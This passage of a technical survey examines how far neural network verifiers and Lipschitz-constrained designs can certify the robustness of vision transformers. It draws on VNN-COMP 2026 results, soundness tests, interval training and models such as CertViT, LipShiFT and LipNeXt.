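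That is a clear difference for this task, and loose bounds can't explain it because the verification was exact. But the networks are tiny and the inputs have little in common with photographs, so the result does not settle how vision transformers compare with other image classifiers.

### What completeness means with softmax

Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks, but whether one can exist for networks with exponentials depends on an open problem in logic. In the 1950s Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm could decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that this question is equivalent to whether an algorithm can always verify networks with certain activation functions, including the sigmoid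 and tanh. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (April 2026) still lists Tarski's problem as open.

Isac and colleagues don't discuss softmax by name, but the operations Tarski allowed are enough to describe a transformer with softmax, layer normalization and ReLU. A positive answer to his question would therefore give an algorithm for verifying these transformers too, although it might be far too slow to use.

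In practice the problem is limited to near-ties. If the smallest true margin is positive, finer splitting will eventually prove it, provided the bounds tighten as the ranges shrink. If it is negative, a fine enough search will eventually find a counterexample. Only a minimum of exactly zero could keep the search going forever. A verifier can avoid this by stopping when its upper and lower limits on the minimum are close enough, as the algorithm in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* does. Isac and colleagues note that finding a network's largest or smallest output to within such a tolerance is NP-complete for many common activation functions. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete.

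### A few loose units or millions

Splitting works well when a few units cause most of the error in the bound, because a handful of splits can then make the bound positive, but it works badly when the error is spread evenly over many units. Suppose each split removes three quarters of one unit's error, as in the exponential example. If 10 units contribute equally, halving the total error takes 7 splits and at most 128 subproblems. With 1,000 units, it takes 667 splits and up to $2^{667}$ subproblems, a 201-digit number.

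Real searches need fewer branches than this worst case because many subproblems are proved early and need no further splits. But if every subproblem had to be split, the 208,000 branches that β-CROWN examined per problem would allow only about 17 rounds of splitting. ViT-B/16 has millions of GELUs and attention weights, so 17 units are unlikely to account for most of the error.

Splitting also needs reasonably tight initial bounds. On one MNIST network with nine layers of sigmoid units, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 100 cases without splitting, and splitting with GenBaB did not increase that number, although 92 cases had withstood attacks. Shi and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds that were too loose. The abstract of *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* likewise describes branch and bound with fast, imprecise bounds as increasingly ineffective on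 larger and harder networks.

The exact encoding grows even faster with the size of the network. In the driving transformer, two heads and ten tokens give 20 rows of ten scores, so the sorting tables would account for about 2,000 of the 2,500 yes-or-no variables. The same encoding for a sparsemax version of ViT-B/16 would need about 1.1 billion such variables for sorting alone. Ladner and colleagues report that even α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. It relies on GenBaB for general nonlinear functions.

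## How much can current verifiers prove on the shared vision transformer benchmark?

The results so far come from separate papers, each with its own networks, images and time limits. VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, by contrast runs every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Its vision transformer benchmark dates from 2023 and has 200 cases. In 2026 the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 of them. A newcomer called ACT scored 200 out of 200, but there are good reasons to doubt that result.

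### Two small transformers and a filter

The α,β-CROWN team built the benchmark from the two tiny transformers introduced earlier, which classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Each has between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

| | Two-layer model | Three-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Radius used in adversarial training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unperturbed images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

Training for the three-layer model also included a small penalty on loose interval bounds. Both models use batch normalization in place of layer normalization. Batch normalization rescales each value with averages stored during training, so in a trained network it is a fixed linear step that adds no approximation error. The verifier therefore avoids layer normalization's division by an uncertain standard deviation, but the proofs don't cover a standard vision transformer.

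Each case pairs one image with an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 1/255, and the tool has 100 seconds to decide it. The team filtered the images much as in the GenBaB tests, dropping those that PGD could attack (here with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts) and those that plain CROWN could easily verify. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each model.

A benchmark score is the share of selected images that a tool proves robust, not the model's certified accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly, PGD changes the answer on 150 of those, and CROWN proves another 250 robust. The benchmark would draw from the remaining 200. A tool that proves 123 of them scores 61.5%, but the model's certified accuracy is (250 + 123)/1,000, or 37.3%. The real sizes of these groups could be quite different, so we can't calculate certified accuracy from a score. We know only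 that certified accuracy can't exceed the accuracy on unperturbed images, which is about 60% for both models.

### The 2026 results

Six tools scored on the benchmark, all running on machines with the same 24-gigabyte graphics card. Ladner and colleagues report these totals:

| Tool | Main technique | Cases proved, of 200 | Place in the regular track |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Bounds with branch and bound | 200 | 10 |
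| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 123 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, exact solving and branch and bound | 111 | 2 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 70 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | Search methods from logic solvers, with bounds | 63 | 4 |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes and intervals | 20 | 8 |

No tool found an adversarial example for any of the 200 images. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of them robust. GenBaB reached a higher rate, 81%, on its team's own four transformers, but in those tests GenBaB had three times as long per image.

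PyRAT and NeuralSAT have similar totals but did well on different cases. The running times come in two blocks of 100, apparently one for each model. The second block is probably the three-layer model, since most tools needed longer there. PyRAT proved 23 cases in the first block and 47 in the second, while NeuralSAT proved 44 and 19. Vibecheck's proofs were split more evenly, 52 and 59, and all of n2v's were in the second block.

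Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck came within 3% of α,β-CROWN's total score in the regular track and received no penalties on any benchmark.

Three of the six tools (ACT, Vibecheck and n2v) are not in the list of entrants in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A jump in the top score in 2026 may therefore reflect a new entrant more than steady progress by existing tools.

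Some established verifiers have no score on this benchmark. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers and activation functions its tool supports, which include neither attention nor softmax. The tool's Python successor, n2v, does have a score, with 20 results. It represents values with star sets, which are zonotopes whose unknowns must also satisfy linear constraints. But n2v also has a mode that samples inputs and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so the 20 results may not all be proofs.

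### ACT's 200 out of 200

Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui of the University of New South Wales developed ACT. They say it computes bounds, splits undecided cases on a graphics card and searches for counterexamples by several methods. They mention no special technique for attention or softmax.

ACT did much worse than the leading tools on several benchmarks of convolutional image classifiers. It proved 35 cases on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. Its team also entered it in the TinyImageNet, VGG16 and certified-training benchmarks compared below, where it solved no cases. It did better on two benchmarks that include smaller convolutional networks, solving 108 of 120 cases on one and 148 of 150 on the other. The second is easy, though, since a deliberately simple baseline tool solved 149.

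The running times are also odd. Not counting start-up, ACT took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on each of the 200 images, while α,β-CROWN's proofs took from about 1.3 seconds to more than a minute. ACT's times vary just as widely on other benchmarks, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where they range from about 1 second to 99. The uniform times on this benchmark suggest that ACT did the same short calculation for every image and never split a case. If so, its bounds would have to be tight enough to prove every image without splitting, although the filter had removed the images that were easy to prove that way.

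ACT drew no penalty on the benchmark, but neither would a program that printed "proved" every time. The organizers don't know the true answer to most cases. They penalize a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and for these 200 images nobody has one. With 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, guessing "proved" pays off whenever

$$10(1-p) - 150p > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \tfrac{1}{16},$$

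where $p$ is the chance of being caught. After 1,000 restarts of PGD on each image, $p$ is probably close to zero. The α,β-CROWN team says in its own description that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers for this reason.

SobolBox, another entrant, samples a network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the samples give no sign of a violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but SobolBox still received full marks on two benchmarks, where it reported 59 and 20 cases as proved.

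ACT's record on other benchmarks is mixed. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, ACT found counterexamples in 585 of the 662 cases where other tools found them. It drew no penalty on the other 77, so it does not simply report every case as proved. But it drew ten penalties in all, three on the collision-avoidance networks and seven on a benchmark about distribution shift.

The seven wrong answers matter more here. That benchmark has 72 cases, of which 64 hold and 8 have counterexamples. ACT proved all 64, found one counterexample and got the other seven cases wrong. It would get the same score by calling every case proved unless it had found a counterexample. The totals aren't enough to confirm that explanation, because an invalid counterexample gets the same penalty as a false proof. However, this benchmark's network contains a curved function, the sigmoid. Apart from the vision transformers,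 the other networks on which ACT has a score use only ReLUs.

ACT's results on the vision transformers may still be correct. All 200 images may well be robust, and ACT may use a very good method for bounding attention. A simple test would be to run ACT on the same networks at a radius large enough for PGD to find adversarial examples. If ACT still reported "proved" for an image with a known adversarial example within that radius, it would be unsound. Until someone reports such a test, 123 is the best-supported figure.

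### How a sound method gives a wrong answer

Most verifiers use methods that are sound in theory, but their implementations can still have bugs. In 2026, a last-minute bug in a tool called Agate invalidated its counterexamples, and the tool received 955 penalties. That error was easy to detect because anyone can run the network on a counterexample and see that it fails. This check can't detect a bug that makes a lower bound slightly too high, because such a bug produces no counterexample to run.

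Disagreements between tools can expose these bugs. *DelBugV* (2023) describes the usual way to settle a case where one verifier reports a counterexample and another reports a proof, which is to run the network on the counterexample. The proof is wrong if the network violates the property on that input; otherwise, the counterexample is wrong. The paper contributes a method for shrinking the network, since a bug is much easier to trace in a small one. Comparing tools this way only works if at least one of them finds a counterexample.

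Rounding is another source of error. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding −0.4 to 10,000,000 gives 10,000,000 again. Suppose a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin as

$$0.1 + \big((-0.4 + 10{,}000{,}000) - 10{,}000{,}000\big).$$

The exact answer is −0.3, which does not prove robustness, but the verifier would accept the computed answer of 0.1 as a proof. Real rounding errors are usually far smaller, so they matter mainly when the bound is close to zero.

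A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers promise soundness under floating-point arithmetic only when the tool runs on a CPU, and in 2026 they chose a machine with a GPU. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* warns that many tools still handle floating-point arithmetic incorrectly.

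The competition's rules also have to allow for rounding. Before the stricter rule of 2026, a counterexample could lie slightly outside the permitted input range, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the slightly enlarged one. The rules still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 in the network's output. A counterexample that violates the property only within this tolerance earns full points, but the organizers don't use it to penalize another tool's proof. A false proof can therefore go unpenalized when the network's class scores are nearly tied.

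### Tests with known answers

A better way to catch false proofs is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) does this with networks that contain counterexamples the designers know about but ordinary attacks such as PGD rarely find. Any tool that reports one of these cases as proved must be wrong.

The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, three well-established verifiers. The verifiers' own searches also missed most of the hidden counterexamples. This is a reason for caution about the vision transformer benchmark, where failed attacks are the only evidence that the unproved images are robust.

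The 2026 competition included a version of this test with 60 cases. The tools proved at most 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and made one error, while NeuralSAT found 13 and made eight errors. Vibecheck found 39 and PyRAT found 7, both without errors. ACT did not enter.

This version could not have tested ACT's handling of attention anyway, because its two networks contain only fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs. The α,β-CROWN team notes that the original *SoundnessBench* also covers vision transformers. Adding some of its vision transformer cases to the competition would make high scores on attention much easier to trust.

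*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies the same idea to rounding. Its 912 C programs range from single activation functions to whole networks. Each comes with a property already known to be true or false, for example because someone checked every possible input. A verifier that analyses the C code has to account for the arithmetic the computer performs, rather than exact arithmetic on real numbers.

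### Proofs that another program can check

Tests can reveal errors in a verifier but can't show that a particular proof is correct. To show that, the verifier would have to output the proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Confirming a proof would then be as easy as confirming a counterexample.

For linear constraints, a short certificate is enough. Suppose a verifier claims that no $x$ and $y$ satisfy all three of these:

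$$2x - y \ge 1, \qquad y \ge 0.5, \qquad x \le 0.5.$$

It can justify the claim with the multipliers 1, 1 and 2. Writing the last constraint as $-x \ge -0.5$ and adding up the three with these multipliers gives

$$(2x - y) + y - 2x \;\ge\; 1 + 0.5 - 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0 \ge 0.5,$$

which is impossible. Finding good multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only a few additions. A mathematical result called Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution.

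In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker on this lemma. They wrote it in Imandra, a system for proving properties of programs, and proved the checker sound. A user would then have to trust only the checker, not the large, fast-changing verifier.

Softmax attention would need more than this because, unlike a ReLU network, an attention layer never reduces to linear constraints, however many splits the verifier makes. The checker would also have to confirm every line and plane that the verifier used to enclose a curved function. For a product, it could compare the plane with the true value at the four corners of the range. For an exponential, it would need a calculation with controlled rounding. The certificates could also be very long, because every branch of a branch-and-bound search needs its own. Ladner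 and colleagues describe proof output as a longer-term goal for the competition and don't yet require it.

### Convolutional networks in the same competition

The 2026 competition also tested convolutional networks with far more parameters. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the only tool that came first or second on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
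|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 38.5% |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 20% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 11.5% |
| Networks trained for certification | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 36.7% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0% |

α,β-CROWN proved every case in the VGG16 row, even though VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, has about 1,900 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. But the perturbations are of a different kind, ranging from a single pixel of a photograph to all 150,528 pixel values. Changing one pixel leaves most of the network's internal values almost fixed, so most of its ReLUs need no approximation. Fifteen of the proofs took less than half a minute each, while the other three took about 18 minutes.

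The number of inputs that can vary also matters for transformers. Another benchmark includes networks that generate images with a vision transformer and have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers can change. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 cases.

The two ResNet benchmarks make a closer comparison, since every pixel can change and the time limit is also 100 seconds. Like the transformer benchmark, they exclude images that plain CROWN could prove, but they include some with known adversarial examples (about 18% for CIFAR-100). Excluding the cases it refuted, α,β-CROWN proved 76% of the CIFAR-100 cases and 86% of the TinyImageNet cases, against 61.5% for the transformers. The ResNets are 30 to 55 times larger, so attention seems to make verification harder for a given size. But the training also differed. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with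 CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to verify.

The benchmark of networks trained for certification has a high share of undecided cases because its designer deliberately chose hard ones. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. He then picked ten images per network, including three on which the verifier had run out of time.

Those full runs give true certified accuracies, which the vision transformer benchmark lacks. In one of them, α,β-CROWN proved robustness at a radius of 2/255 for 66.0% of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, on a convolutional network that classifies 83.5% of them correctly. The better of the two vision transformers classifies only 62.2% of images correctly without perturbation, so even a perfect verifier could not give it a certified accuracy of 66.0%, despite its benchmark's smaller radius of 1/255.

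## Can a vision transformer be designed or trained to be easy to certify?

The convolutional network with 66.0% certified accuracy was trained to have tight bounds as well as correct answers. Another option is to build a network whose sensitivity to its input has a known limit, so that a proof takes one ordinary forward pass and needs no verifier. Researchers have tried both approaches on transformers, but the results with attention are poor so far, and the best certified models derived from vision transformers don't use it.

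### Training on interval bounds

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) made the case for training a network on its own interval bounds. For each training image, the program runs interval arithmetic from the pixels to the class scores. This gives a lower bound $m_j$ on the margin over each wrong class $j$, and training minimizes

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

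The interval loss is the usual classification loss with every margin replaced by its lower bound. If there is only one wrong class and the true class leads it by a margin of 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13. If the interval lower bound on that margin is −1, the interval loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Adversarial training uses the worst perturbation that PGD finds, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss. The interval loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but it can be far above it.

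Interval training takes little compute because the rule for an ordinary layer is simple. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule, under which a layer with weight matrix $W$ turns a box with centre $c$ and half-width $\delta$ into one with centre $Wc$ and half-width $|W|\delta$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.

The same rule explains the loss of accuracy. Suppose every unit in a layer has 768 inputs, and every weight has magnitude $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036, with a random sign. The layer roughly preserves the typical size of its inputs, but it widens intervals about 28-fold. Two such layers widen them 768-fold, although the true range (ignoring activation functions) grows only about 22-fold, because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel.

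Training can tighten interval bounds by shrinking the weights or by avoiding computations that rely on cancellation. To keep intervals from widening, the absolute values of each unit's weights must sum to at most 1. If a unit spreads that total evenly over 768 inputs, its output is typically only about 1/28 as large as one of its inputs. The trained network has tight bounds because it avoids computations that interval arithmetic handles badly, but some of those computations would have helped it classify images.

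### What convolutional networks achieve

The six networks in the competition's certified-training benchmark were trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues report the results of the full α,β-CROWN runs on all six.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
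| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the accuracy of the standard network on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images by 26 points.

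At 2/255, widening the network raises its accuracy by nearly 2 points and lowers its certified accuracy by nearly 6. But the verifier also times out on more than twice as many images for the wide network, leaving them undecided. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the standard one on 72.6%. The wide network may be more robust but harder to verify.

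### Intervals and attention

Fewer results are available for transformers. Interval training worked well on Xu and colleagues' sentence classifier, but the competition's three-layer vision transformer was trained with interval bounds only as a small penalty.

A rough calculation shows why this method handles attention poorly. Suppose the query and key entries in a ViT-B/16 head have magnitude 1 and can each move by 0.1. Under interval arithmetic, each score, a sum of 64 products divided by 8, can move by about 1.6 in either direction. If all 197 scores start equal, each token has a weight of 0.5%, but the upper limit on that weight is 11%. These upper limits add up to about 22, while the actual weights must add up to 1, so the bounds on the weighted average can be far too wide.

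Training could narrow these intervals by shrinking the queries and keys until all the scores are close to zero. Attention would then give every token nearly the same weight regardless of the image, and the network would lose most of the benefit of attention.

### A certificate from one pass

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the constant is $L$ and the image changes by a Euclidean distance of $r$, the vector of class scores changes by at most $Lr$.

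The prediction changes when some wrong class catches up with the true one. For a given movement of the score vector, the margin shrinks fastest if the true class's score falls and the wrong class's score rises by equal amounts. Each then changes by $Lr/\sqrt{2}$, so the margin shrinks by $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$. If the margin starts at $M$, the prediction can't change as long as

$$r < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

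For a margin of 1 and a constant of 2, the certified radius is $1/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.354. An image change of that length can move the scores by at most 0.707. In the worst case, one score falls by 0.5 and the other rises by 0.5, so they tie.

The usual test radius is 36/255, or about 0.141 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A single pixel value can change by up to 36 grey levels if no others change, but if all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can change by only about 0.65 of a grey level. The results below therefore can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ results above.

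The formula needs a tight upper bound on $L$. The simplest bound is the product of all the layers' constants, which can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, although together they leave every input unchanged. Twelve such pairs give a bound of nearly 17 million for a network whose true constant is 1.

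Designers can avoid this problem with orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances. A chain of such layers and suitable activation functions has a constant of at most 1, and mismatched layers don't loosen this bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to enforce the limit: a penalty during training, a formula that turns any set of parameters into suitable weights, and an optimizer that moves only among orthogonal matrices.

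Certification requires large margins as well as a known Lipschitz constant. With $L = 1$, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of at least 0.20, so training usually includes a loss that rewards margins of that size. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet classified it with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to remove the whole margin. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

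### Why dot-product attention has no constant

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let the three tokens be 0, $t$ and $-t$, and let the queries, keys and values equal the tokens.

The first token's query is 0, so all its scores are 0 and its output is the plain average of the three tokens, which is also 0. If we raise this token slightly to $x$, its scores with the other two become $xt$ and $-xt$, and attention shifts towards $t$. For a tiny change, the output moves

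$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2t^2}{3}$$

times as far as the input. The second term is the variance of the three tokens. The factor is 1 for $t = 1$, 67 for $t = 10$ and about 6,667 for $t = 100$, and it has no upper limit.

The tokens in a vision transformer stay bounded because pixel values are bounded and layer normalization fixes the scale of each token. Dot-product self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, as Kim and colleagues point out, but that constant may still be too large to be useful for certification.

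Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that for $n$ tokens from a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is at most $C\sqrt{n}$, where $C$ depends on the size of the tokens and the weights but not on $n$. This growth rate is the best possible for reasonable sequence lengths, and for extremely long sequences they give another bound that does not depend on $n$. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so $\sqrt{n}$ is only about 14, and the number of tokens is not the main problem.

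Odonnat and colleagues write out a bound of this kind, which they use to limit how much attention responds to a change on average. For a single head and tokens of length at most $R$, it is

$$\|O\|\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{3n + (12n+3)\,R^4\,\|A\|^2}, \qquad A = \frac{Q^{\top}K}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ are the trained matrices for queries, keys, values and output, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Odonnat and colleagues report an average token length of about 20. With $n = 197$, $R = 20$, $d = 64$ and norms of 1 for the four matrices, the bound is about 2,400. They note that $\|A\|$ is at least 1 in practice, which raises the bound to about 19,500. A certificate would have to divide the margin by a product of such bounds over 12 layers.

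### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative that computes each score from the distance between the query and the key:

$$s_{ij} = -\frac{\|q_i - k_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

In L2 attention, one token attends more to another the closer their vectors are. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for inputs of any magnitude, provided each head uses the same matrix for queries and keys. The bound on this constant in the Euclidean norm grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For one head with the dimensions of ViT-B/16 and matrix norms of 1, the bound is about 24, a hundredth of the bound for dot-product attention.

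Kim and colleagues tested L2 attention in language models that predict text one character at a time. With four layers, the prediction error was 1.032 for standard attention and 1.040 for L2 attention. When they also divided each attention layer by the bound on its Lipschitz constant, so that the constant was at most 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the error rose to 1.135. That version needed 16 layers to reach 1.029. Most of the increase in error at four layers therefore came from forcing the constant down rather than from changing how the attention scores are computed.

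*LipsFormer* (2023) replaced more of the vision transformer. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it computes attention scores with a scaled cosine similarity, subtracts the mean in normalization without dividing by the standard deviation, and weights the residual connections. These changes were mainly meant to stabilize training, and the paper reports no certified accuracy.

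### CertViT

In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) tried to certify pretrained vision transformers. They replaced dot-product attention with L2 attention, briefly trained the new attention layers, and then reduced each layer's Lipschitz constant by alternating two steps.

The proximal step moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, 0.01 in most experiments, and sets weights with a magnitude below that amount to zero. This reduces how much the layer can stretch its inputs. The projection step then adjusts the weights so that, on sample data, the layer's outputs stay within a set tolerance of the pretrained layer's outputs. Each layer goes through these steps separately, so the layers can be processed in parallel. A final round of fine-tuning recovers some of the lost accuracy.

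The table gives results at a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

| Data and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Constant before | Constant after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 81.4% | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 layers | 55.3% | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 12.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 12 layers | 42.4% | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 2 × 10²⁸ | 13.2 |
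| ImageNet, ViT-T/16 | 63.0% | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10.9 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 78.8% | 73.2% | 59.3% | 0% | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1,720 |

The constant is much smaller after these reductions, but still too large to certify images for ViT-B/16. With a constant of 1,720, a certificate at this radius needs a margin of about 343. Gupta and Verma tested 14 pretrained ImageNet models and could certify images only for the two smallest, ViT-T/16 and DeiT-T. They attribute the other models' failures to a very loose bound that grows with depth and the number of parameters. The PGD result for ViT-B/16 is consistent with that explanation, since 59.3% of images withstood the attack.

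The same procedure worked much better without attention. A small convolutional network reached 81.2% accuracy and 69.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a constant of 1.9.

### Shifts in place of attention

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) reports far better figures for what it calls a vision transformer, but the model has no attention. It is based on ShiftViT, which replaces each attention layer with a shift. Some of a token's entries move to the neighbouring position on the left, others move right, up or down, and the rest stay where they are. The shift has no trained parameters and can't increase distances, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

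Information still passes between tokens, but in a fixed pattern and with weights that don't depend on the image. This removes the products, exponentials and divisions that make attention hard to bound. LipShiFT's results are evidence that the overall layout of a transformer can be certified once attention is removed, but they don't show whether attention itself can be.

Menon and colleagues also removed the division from normalization and replaced GELU, whose Lipschitz constant is about 1.12, with an activation function whose constant is 1. On CIFAR-10, LipShiFT classified 71.8% of images correctly and certified 63.2% against perturbations of up to 36/255. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 65.0%, so the certificates cover almost all the images it still classified correctly. Training with generated images raised accuracy to 73.6% and certified accuracy to 65.2%. A convolutional ResNet of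 the same size, also trained with generated images, reached 87.0% accuracy and 78.1% certified accuracy.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) took the idea further in *LipNeXt*. They avoided attention because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". They chose shifts because any single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges and preserves every distance must be a shift, apart from a possible change of sign. Its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. LipNeXt alternates shifts with orthogonal matrices, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 by design.

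The table compares the three designs at 36/255, without generated training images. Each cell gives accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Model | How tokens exchange information | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 75.1%, 33.1% | 46.2%, 9.1% | 36.3%, 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 71.8%, 63.2% | 43.3%, 34.1% | 36.2%, 28.1% |
| LipNeXt | Shifts | 85.0%, 73.2% | 57.4%, 44.1% | 45.5%, 35.0% |

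The models differ greatly in size. LipNeXt has 256 million parameters here, LipShiFT 49 million and CertViT between 4 and 9 million. Menon and colleagues list CertViT at about ten times its real size, which makes their comparison look more even than it is. A larger CertViT trained from scratch for large margins might have higher certified accuracy, although CertViT's ImageNet results suggest that size makes the bound worse.

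On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. The much smaller ViT-B/16, pre-trained on far more images, reached 84.2% accuracy, but with no robustness guarantee.

### When the constant is too low

A Lipschitz certificate is unsound if the program underestimates the Lipschitz constant, because dividing by too small a constant gives too large a radius.

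Menon and colleagues multiply LipShiFT's constant by one minus the dropout rate. Dropout switches off random units during training, but in PyTorch, the framework they used, it does nothing at test time. The tested network's constant is therefore no smaller, and the adjustment makes the certificates look stronger than they are. At a dropout rate of 0.6, it would enlarge every certified radius by a factor of 2.5. In one of their experiments, that rate gave the lowest accuracy but the highest certified accuracy, and they attribute the high certified accuracy to the adjustment. LipShiFT's certified figures are best treated as estimates until someone recomputes them without the adjustment.

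CertViT and LipShiFT also estimate how much each matrix can stretch a vector with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix. Brau and colleagues warn that the estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes it too low. Underestimating each of 24 layers by 2% would make the product 38% too low and the certified radius about 1.6 times too large. Other methods avoid this problem by approaching the value from above.

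Such errors can matter in practice. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found serious flaws in the reference software for GloRo, another Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of the images. LipNeXt doesn't need the power method, but it trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee depends on the matrices staying close enough to orthogonal despite rounding errors.

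### Do accuracy and certifiability have to conflict?

Odonnat and colleagues give a reason to expect a conflict. They measured how strongly each type of component in a vision transformer responds to changes in its input, averaged over many pairs of inputs. Attention responded most, followed by the two MLP layers and then layer normalization. They then adapted pretrained models to new tasks in more than 1,000 training runs, updating one type of component at a time. Updating the more responsive components gave better and more stable results.

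The same tension is more extreme in language models. Odonnat and colleagues report that a 145-million-parameter transformer in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) needed a Lipschitz constant of up to 10²⁶⁴ to match an ordinary baseline. With a constant that large, no conceivable margin would give a useful certificate.

Neither result proves that the conflict is unavoidable. The fine-tuning experiments measured an average response in single components and did not test certified accuracy. A certificate depends on the ratio of the margin to the whole network's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all the class scores by 10 makes the constant ten times larger but leaves every certified radius the same. LipShiFT, for example, has a reported constant of 192 on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.1 for CertViT, yet it certifies nearly twice as many images.

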